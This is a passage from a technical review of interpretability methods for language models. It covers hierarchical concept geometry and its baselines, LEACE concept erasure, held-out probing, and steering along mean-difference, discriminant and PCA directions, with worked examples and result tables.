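Near-perpendicular words are not sufficient, however. The result also needs the child's words to be among the parent's. Draw $m_w$ words at random from the whitened vocabulary, call them a parent category, and call $m_z$ of them a child. On average,

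$$\mu_w^\top\mu_w=\frac{d}{m_w},\qquad \mu_z^\top\mu_w=\frac{d}{m_w},$$

because each child word meets itself once in the parent's mean. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the right angle appears. The cosine between the two means is $\sqrt{m_z/m_w}$, which is 0.5 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words. A map of cosines would thus display the tree even if the words had random vectors.

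The simplices arise in the same way as Bookstein's triangles of random specimens. For a random list of 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, the words used for fitting lie on average about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre along their own mean direction, while the rest of the vocabulary is centred near zero. Each list therefore occupies its own corner in a plot.

### The reply and the revised controls

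Park accepted in a published reply that the original experiments lacked baselines, and described new ones. When the researchers paired each child with a random parent, the cosine between $\ell_w$ and $\ell_z-\ell_w$ was no longer near zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But shuffling the output vectors among the tokens while keeping the WordNet sets preserved the right angles, which confirms the effect of nesting. When they split the training data so that a child's words were no longer automatically among its parent's, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

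This is a much better control, though its strength depends on how thoroughly the split removes the overlap. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, who follow the same procedure, fit each vector on 70 per cent of a category's words, drawn independently for each category. About 70 per cent of the words used for the child are then still among those used for the parent. For plain means of random vectors, the expected cosines are:

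| Words used for parent and child | Child a quarter of the parent's size | Equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| All of the child's words are in the parent | 0 | Undefined (same words) |
| 70 per cent of each, drawn independently | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| No words in common | −0.45 | −0.71 |

A random parent corresponds to the bottom row, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Shuffled vectors with the same 70 per cent sampling are a fairer baseline, but they can be quite close to zero when the child is small. Using separate words for parent and child would make the contrast clearer.

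With separate words, the right angle also amounts to a more familiar held-out test. It means that words not used to estimate the parent vector have an average projection onto it equal to its length.

The plots in the critique also have problems. Golechha and colleagues tested emotions too, and expected words for joy to have negative positions on the "sadness" axis because joy and sadness are opposites, but the words were spread around zero. Park objected that they made the plot with vectors for sadness and for all emotions, without estimating one for joy. With the same word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference of the two, which is far from a right angle. Opposites can also fit the same sentences, so there is no strong reason to expect a negative cosine between their output vectors.

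A reader of the critique questioned the two-dimensional plots in both the original paper and the critique. The words that define "mammal" also help to define "animal", so they must land in the quadrant that is positive on both axes. The reader added that the original code appears to remove the second vector's component along the first before plotting. If so, the axes are perpendicular by construction, and neither the animal plot nor the nonsense plot tests orthogonality. The algebra for nested sets doesn't depend on these plots.

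### Where held-out words fall

The original paper also reports a separate result that none of this affects. For each WordNet category, Park and colleagues fitted the vector on 80 per cent of the words and projected the other 20 per cent onto it. The average position along the vector, divided by the vector's length, should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for random words. The averages were close to these values for most categories.

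Lists of unrelated objects can't reproduce the held-out result, because an unseen word from such a list has an expected position of zero, whether the output vectors are trained or random. The result is therefore evidence that words of one category share a component in the trained model, even if the triangles and right angles are weak evidence of structure.

This result does not show that the model's vectors classify new words correctly, because it is an average with its standard error. Suppose a category has 100 test words with a mean of 1, and the 95 per cent interval around that mean is 0.1 either way. Individual words then have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If other words spread as widely around zero, a threshold halfway between zero and the category mean would classify 84 per cent of each group correctly. Across the whole vocabulary, that threshold would wrongly place about 40,000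 tokens in the category.

The word lists may also flatter the result. They include plurals, verb tenses, and capitalised and lower-case versions of each word, so a random split can put "dog" in training and "dogs" in the test. For a plain mean vector, if each test word has $k$ relatives among the training words and their vectors have correlation $\rho$, even a category of randomly chosen words has an expected held-out position of

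$$\frac{k\rho}{1+k\rho}.$$

With four versions of each word, an 80 per cent split gives $k=2.4$, and a correlation of 0.5 yields 0.55 instead of zero. Keeping all versions of a word on the same side of the split would reveal this inflation, but shuffling the output vectors would not, because shuffling also destroys the resemblance between "dog" and "dogs".

The method also works only for categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can't handle "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player, and Golechha and colleagues note that it can't handle properties such as sycophancy and truthfulness.

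### A hierarchy from word statistics

Suppose the hierarchical geometry in Gemma is real. It could still come from something simpler than a mechanism for representing hierarchies. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. Their measure of co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $s$ between two words. The curve they fitted is

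$$f(s)=1.967\,e^{-1.235s},$$

which gives 0.57 at one step and 0.17 at two.

Word2vec derives its vectors approximately from the leading eigenvectors of such a co-occurrence matrix. For a balanced binary tree, Nava and Wyart prove that these eigenvectors follow the tree's branches from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the first eigenvector is nearly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. PCA can therefore recover a hierarchy without labels just because related words occur together.

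Across many 15-word trees from WordNet, the leading eigenvectors of both word2vec and Gemma's output vectors spanned much the same subspaces as the theory predicted. The match was far worse when the words were shuffled.

Vectors built from the fitted co-occurrence curve also gave the near-right angles between parents and children that Park and colleagues found. This shows that pairwise word statistics can be sufficient to produce those angles, though Gemma may also use other information. The test has the same weakness as the original. Its baseline assigns random parents, which removes the overlap between word lists along with the meaning, so some of the near-orthogonality in both tests may come from nested word lists.

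### Mathematical concepts with separate texts

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested the geometry on mathematical concepts, where inclusion is exactly defined (every abelian group is a group, and every group is a monoid). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts, and Gangloff recorded other models' activations at the last token of each text. Parent and child concepts have separate texts, so a right angle can't result from nesting one concept's texts inside the other's.

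As expected, the LDA-type estimator of Park and colleagues, applied to 32 mathematical structures in two models, did not give a right angle between the parent vector and the step from parent to child. The average cosine between them was −0.67 to −0.68, and it was −0.70 when a random unrelated concept replaced the parent. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be −0.71, as in the bottom row of the table above. Assuming equal lengths, the measured values correspond to a cosine of about 0.09 between a concept and its parent, and 0.02 between unrelated concepts.

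This is not a direct replication, because Gangloff used activations on whole texts and Park and colleagues used output vectors of single words. The estimator may also be at fault. With centred mean-difference vectors, texts about a concept scored 72 to 85 per cent as high on its parent as the parent's own texts did, and parents could be told from unrelated structures with an AUROC of about 0.9. The activations therefore do place related concepts near each other. The LDA-type vectors barely show this, probably because whitening and inverting a covariance amplify noise when there are at most 90 texts per concept and thousands of dimensions.

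Word statistics alone, however, could account for the relationship between the scores and distance in the inclusion graph. Gangloff represented each text by its weighted counts of words and word pairs, compressed to 512 dimensions, and repeated the analysis. The scores fell with distance just as they did for the activations. After a regression removed what the word statistics explained, the remaining scores no longer fell with distance. The concept vectors also did not show which of two concepts includes the other, since a concept's ancestors scored no higher than unrelated structures at the same distance.

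Word counts also separated the texts by concept better than the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79. The average input vector over the whole text, taken before any layer had processed it, scored 0.90. The last token's input vector alone scored 0.50, so using it as the baseline would have made the network look responsible for all the separation.

The same baseline can also strengthen a claim. Gangloff trained a probe to judge statements of the form "$x$ is a $c$", leaving out all statements about one structure at a time. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group $S_3$, a non-abelian group, is an abelian group. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. The same kind of probe scored 0.20 with word counts.

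A linear probe on word counts can't combine an object with a structure, so it was never likely to succeed. For the same reason, the comparison shows that the network has combined the two into something a linear probe can read. Gangloff checked that the probe's score did not simply reflect how many structures each object belongs to. The score fell below chance when averaging removed the information about the structure.

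### Gene counts in place of a latent space

A close parallel comes from biology, where TranscriptFormer, a large model trained on the gene activity of individual cells, separates cell types in its latent space. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) asked how much of that separation requires the model. They replaced each cell's gene counts with the genes' ranks within the cell, selected informative genes, and used PCA to reduce the data to 220 components. They then fitted LDA on donors 1 to 16 and applied it to donors 17 to 31.

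The LDA plots separated six cell types from the spleen, and separated macrophages, a type of immune cell, by whether they came from spleen, muscle or blood. Souza and Mehta judged the result qualitatively similar to the published result for TranscriptFormer. Splitting by donor is a sound precaution, but the comparison is visual, and two representations can both produce well-separated plots even if one classifies cells better.

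Their main experiments, which use logistic regression instead of LDA, do measure the difference. On cell types from 26 human tissues, the simple pipeline had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cells and false alarms) of 0.887, against 0.911 for TranscriptFormer. TranscriptFormer's lead was small but consistent, covering 294 of the 330 combinations of tissue and cell type. In a separate test of transferring labels between eight mammalian species, an even simpler method scored 0.679 and TranscriptFormer scored 0.515.

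The results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the gene counts. The method that did best between species did clearly worse than TranscriptFormer on the human tissues until the researchers added a step to select informative genes. Without that step, the latent space would have seemed to contain much more information that the gene counts lacked.

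## Removing and steering along the directions found

Even when a direction predicts a property with high held-out accuracy, a probe might predict it just as well from the rest of the latent space, and the network might not use the property at all. To test the first possibility, researchers remove the direction and train a new probe on what remains. To test the second, they remove the direction or shift the latent vectors along it while the network runs, and check whether the output changes.

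### Inside and outside the subspace

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares five ways of finding the subspace that represents a property. Its main test uses HuBERT, a speech model with 768 dimensions per layer, and two properties of a short frame of audio: which of 39 speech sounds (phones) it contains, and which of 40 people is speaking.

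The first three methods are LDA, between-group PCA and logistic regression, whose weight vectors span the subspace. The fourth uses the covariance between the activations and each class label. This covariance points from the overall mean towards the class mean, so this method gives nearly the same result as between-group PCA. The fifth is LEACE, a method for erasing a property. Random directions serve as a baseline.

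Earlier work on erasure often used the same data to find the subspace and to train the probe. Naowarat and colleagues instead found the subspaces on five hours of speech from 40 speakers, trained the probes on four hours from 40 different speakers, and tested the probes on another 100 minutes from the second group.

They took four measurements, all with linear probes. Retention is the accuracy on the property inside the subspace, and remaining decodability, which they call leakage, is the accuracy outside it. Purity and interference are the error rates on a second property, inside and outside the subspace respectively. If a subspace isolates speech sounds from speakers, a probe inside it can't identify the speaker, and a probe outside it identifies the speaker as well as before the subspace was removed.

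| Method | Phones, inside | Phones, outside | Speakers, inside | Speakers, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0% | 85.6% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| LDA | 82.5% | 86.0% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| Between-group PCA | 76.6% | 29.6% | 18.1% | 54.3% |
| Covariance with labels | 76.6% | 29.6% | 18.0% | 54.4% |
| LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| Random directions | 57.9% | 87.6% | 7.5% | 77.4% |
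| *Whole space* | 87.8% | | 79.9% | |
| *Always guessing the largest class* | 7.8% | | 2.7% | |

Projecting onto the subspace found by logistic regression or LDA keeps nearly all the phone information, yet removing the LDA subspace lowers phone accuracy only from 87.8 to 86.0 per cent. Removing random directions lowers it to 87.6 per cent. A probe can therefore read the phones from the LDA subspace, and almost as accurately from the directions that remain after its removal.

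Naowarat and colleagues found the same thing for gender in short biographies represented with the text model BERT. A single LDA direction classified gender with 99.3 per cent accuracy, and a new probe still reached 99.0 per cent after they removed that direction. After LEACE, probe accuracy was 58.6 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for guessing.

Phone and speaker information interfered little with each other. Removing any of the phone subspaces raised the error on speakers from 20.1 per cent to at most 22.6. But the speaker subspace from between-group PCA did not isolate speaker information. A probe restricted to this subspace identified 61 per cent of the phones and only 18 per cent of the speakers, and a probe restricted to a random subspace did almost as well on phones.

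### Why so much remains after LDA

The two-axis example from Haufe and colleagues shows how a property can survive the removal of its best discriminant. There the classes differ only on axis 1, by 3, but the LDA direction is $(1,2)$. Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular one, $(2,-1)$. The class means lie 6 apart in the score $2x_1-x_2$, whose within-class variance is

$$4(1.02)+0.15+4(0.30)=5.43 .$$

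Accuracy is therefore still 90.1 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent before. Removing the mean-difference direction leaves only axis 2, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this holds in general. If all the classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, and if the means differ, some linear predictor can. The first half follows from convexity. With a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. If the means coincide, every class therefore gets the same average prediction, and always guessing that value does at least as well.

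To erase a property from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the data, in four steps:

1. Whiten the activations, using their total covariance.
2. Project each whitened point onto the subspace spanned by the differences between the whitened class means.
3. Undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

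With two classes, this reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta .$$

LEACE thus computes each point's LDA score with the filter, then moves the point along the pattern, the mean-difference line, until that score is average. In the two-axis example, it replaces a centred point $(x_1,x_2)$ with $(-2x_2,x_2)$, so axis 1 holds the value predicted from the noise on axis 2. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for setting axis 1 to its mean. Both edits leave a linear probe at chance.

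The formula also explains why, in the table, LEACE matches LDA inside the subspace and the covariance method outside it, to within 0.1 points. The part LEACE removes from a point depends only on that point's LDA scores. The part it keeps contains the same linear information as the data after an ordinary projection that removes the differences between class means.

The guarantee has limits. The two classes in the earlier cross example already have equal means, so LEACE would change nothing and a curved boundary would still separate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the class means are equal. Suppose one class has the value $-1$ nine times in ten and $9$ otherwise, and the other has the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the value no weight. But a threshold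 at zero classifies 90 per cent of points correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81.

### Erasure on new data

The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In the table, LEACE leaves speaker accuracy at 54.4 per cent, far above the 2.7 per cent expected by chance. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspace on the same data as the probe, and so on the same 40 speakers, it looked nearly perfect, and speaker accuracy outside it fell to chance.

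Forty class means span at most 39 dimensions, and 40 new people may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers and kept different numbers of directions:

| Directions kept | Speakers, inside | Speakers, outside | Phone errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 36.6% |

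More speakers help, but removing nearly all the speaker information takes hundreds of directions and damages phone recognition. In the whole space, phone recognition has an error rate of 12.2 per cent.

Sampling noise can make erasure fail even when the classes stay the same. In the earlier example with two spherical classes 4 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, a mean-difference direction fitted on 200 statements is 66 degrees from the true one. Removing it makes the two class means equal on those 200 statements, so a probe trained on them does no better than chance. On new statements the true means are still 3.65 standard deviations apart, and a probe with enough training data would reach 96.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.7 before erasure. Even if the direction were fitted on ten statements per dimension, a probe could still reach 62 per cent. Anyone who reports remaining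 decodability should therefore fit the eraser and train the probe on different data.

### Removing part of speech from a running model

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to test whether language models rely on parts of speech. They erased part-of-speech information from the input to each layer in turn, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones, and measured how well the model still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69.

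This is good evidence that the removed directions matter, although a random subspace is a weak control. A random 17-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions holds about 0.4 per cent of the variance on average, and the subspace that separates parts of speech could hold far more. A stricter control would remove other directions that hold as much variance.

The increase in error also depends on the erasure method. A similar method that ignores correlations between dimensions raised the error to 3.24 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that this method removed more unrelated information, so using it alone would have overstated the model's reliance on part of speech.

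Erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time reduced accuracy most at layer 11, whereas previous probing work had found part of speech easiest to decode from earlier layers. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can therefore miss the one where removal reduces accuracy most.

### Steering with means and with discriminants

If a later layer computes a linear readout $r^\top x$ of the activations $x$, adding a vector $v$ to $x$ changes the readout by $r^\top v$. For any $r$, adding the difference between the class means, $\delta$, changes the readout by exactly the average difference in readout between the classes, $r^\top\delta$, whereas adding a discriminant direction need not.

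In the two-axis example, moving the lower class's mean, $(-1.5,0)$, along the LDA direction until it has the same LDA score as the other class's mean takes a step of $(0.6,1.2)$. The point lands at $(-0.9,1.2)$, still on the lower class's side on axis 1 and about three standard deviations out on axis 2, where the classes don't differ. A later layer that uses the LDA weights would respond fully to this step, but one that reads axis 1 would not.

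In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark also compared the effects of steering LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters along the two kinds of direction. They showed each model two Spanish–English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label, and shifted the activations at the end of the third statement. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. They found the discriminant direction with logistic regression, which they prove recovers the LDA direction when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and data are unlimited.

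| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The probes classified the translations about equally well, but the mean difference was much better at steering the smaller model. Its advantage was smaller in the larger model, where logistic regression fitted on cities was better at making the model treat true statements as false (0.99 against 0.89).

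Part of the gap may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. Under this rule the mean-difference vector has length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ and the other has length $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the two-axis example the lengths are 3 and 1.34. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction itself.

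More recent results show that the mean difference is not always the best direction to steer along. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the mean-difference direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

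They also built a direction from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones. It distinguished real from invented places about as well as the other direction did, and adding it cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. The two directions are 83 degrees apart and had opposite effects on behaviour despite their almost equal accuracy.

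*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that mean-difference steering works when the direction lines up with the weights that turn activations into output words. That could explain the failure on invented places, but it also means steering success depends partly on what the model does after the chosen layer.

### What separation predicts about steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. Steering worked on average, but it moved the answer the wrong way for about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst.

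Each steering vector is the average of 250 differences between a matching and a non-matching answer to the same question. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set had equal length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Steering worked better where the differences pointed in similar directions and where the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

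Separation along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the mean-difference line, and LDA separated the classes even in sets that were hard to steer. The LDA results can't support Braun's conclusion that separation predicts steering whichever projection one uses. Braun fitted LDA on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on the same points. With so few points in so many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling. Measuring separation on held-out activations might give a different result.

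Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets, measuring separation on one half of each dataset and steering on the other. The best predictor was

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ +\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-},$$

the squared mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steering success was 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for dataset or layer.

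For classes of equal size, this ratio is another form of the between-class share of the variance, since

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_B)}{\operatorname{tr}(S_T)}=\frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+2}.$$

The two always rank datasets in the same order. A measure of how strongly the labels dominate the space can therefore be informative about steering even when it is only weakly informative about a probe's accuracy on those labels.

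Some of the correlation could reflect vector length. Both studies measure steerability as the change in the model's preference per unit of the steering multiplier. If the vectors keep their natural length, as Braun's do, a longer vector has a larger effect per unit and also increases the ratio's numerator, which is the vector's squared length. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor could affect both the ratio and steerability. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio mainly tracked how closely the mean difference matched that direction.

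### A language axis from principal components

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and used PCA to find a direction that controls which language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on activations from translated sentence pairs, kept 150 components and chose the one with the largest gap between the two languages, measured in standard deviations. With 20,000 pairs, the number used for the smaller models, choosing a component this way would give a gap of only about 0.03 standard deviations if the language labels were random.

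In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters from almost nothing to 99.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 2.7 per cent. Another principal component with similar variance would have been a stricter control.

Srivastav also compared the PCA axis with the mean difference, changing the activations by the same amount with each. Steering into Chinese succeeded in 24.5 per cent of cases with PCA and 11.2 per cent with the mean difference. In the other direction, the rates were 47.5 and 25.2 per cent. The mean difference therefore isn't always the stronger choice, though Srivastav does not claim that PCA is better in general.

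Switching the language sometimes disrupted the model's other behaviour. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy from 92 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because of badly formatted answers. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, a failure that would not show up in a score based only on counting Chinese characters.

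Removing the axis gave a less clear result than adding to it. When the model was writing Chinese, removal in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its normal 89 per cent, while removal at the last layer cut it to 17.6 per cent. Srivastav takes this as evidence that the axis is causally useful, not that the model needs it, and suggests that the axis is one part of a broader representation of language.

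### When intervention misleads

Steering can work through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that true and false statements have the values $+1$ and $-1$ on axis 1, which doesn't affect later layers. Axis 2 is always zero on ordinary text, but changing it would change the output. The direction $(1,1)$ then classifies every statement correctly, because $x_1+x_2$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. Adding $(2,2)$ to a false statement's activation changes the output, but only because it changes the value on axis 2. The network doesn't use truth on ordinary text, because its output doesn't depend on axis 1 and axis 2 never varies.

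Removing the direction $(1,1)$ by ordinary projection is just as misleading. It turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$, which again disturbs axis 2 and changes the output. Adding the mean difference, $(2,0)$, doesn't change the output, and neither does LEACE, which only sets axis 1 to zero, so both give the right answer in this case.

Steering tests are still vulnerable to confounds. In the last row of Marks and Tegmark's table, the direction was the mean difference between text with likely and unlikely endings. Its probe classified truth poorly across their datasets, but the direction still steered the truth labels well, perhaps because likely translations are usually true (the correlation was 0.95). Successful steering therefore can't show whether the direction represents truth or likelihood. Repeating the test on negated statements, where the likelier ending is often false, would help to separate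 the two.

A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. The vector may be too short to have an effect or so long that it breaks the model, or it may be applied at the wrong layer. In Srivastav's experiments, the best layers depended on the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. The estimated direction may also be mostly sampling noise. Or the network may combine the property with something else, so that a fixed shift helps on some inputs and hurts on others, as it did in Braun's tests.

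Removal can also fail to show that a network uses a property if the network stores that property redundantly. For example, if the property is stored on two axes and the network can use either one, removing only one leaves the output unchanged. In HuBERT, a probe still identified 86 per cent of the phones after the removal of the LDA subspace, so the model could still be using phone information even if it behaved normally without that subspace. Before concluding that a network doesn't use a property, a researcher should check on new data that probes can no longer decode it from what remains.
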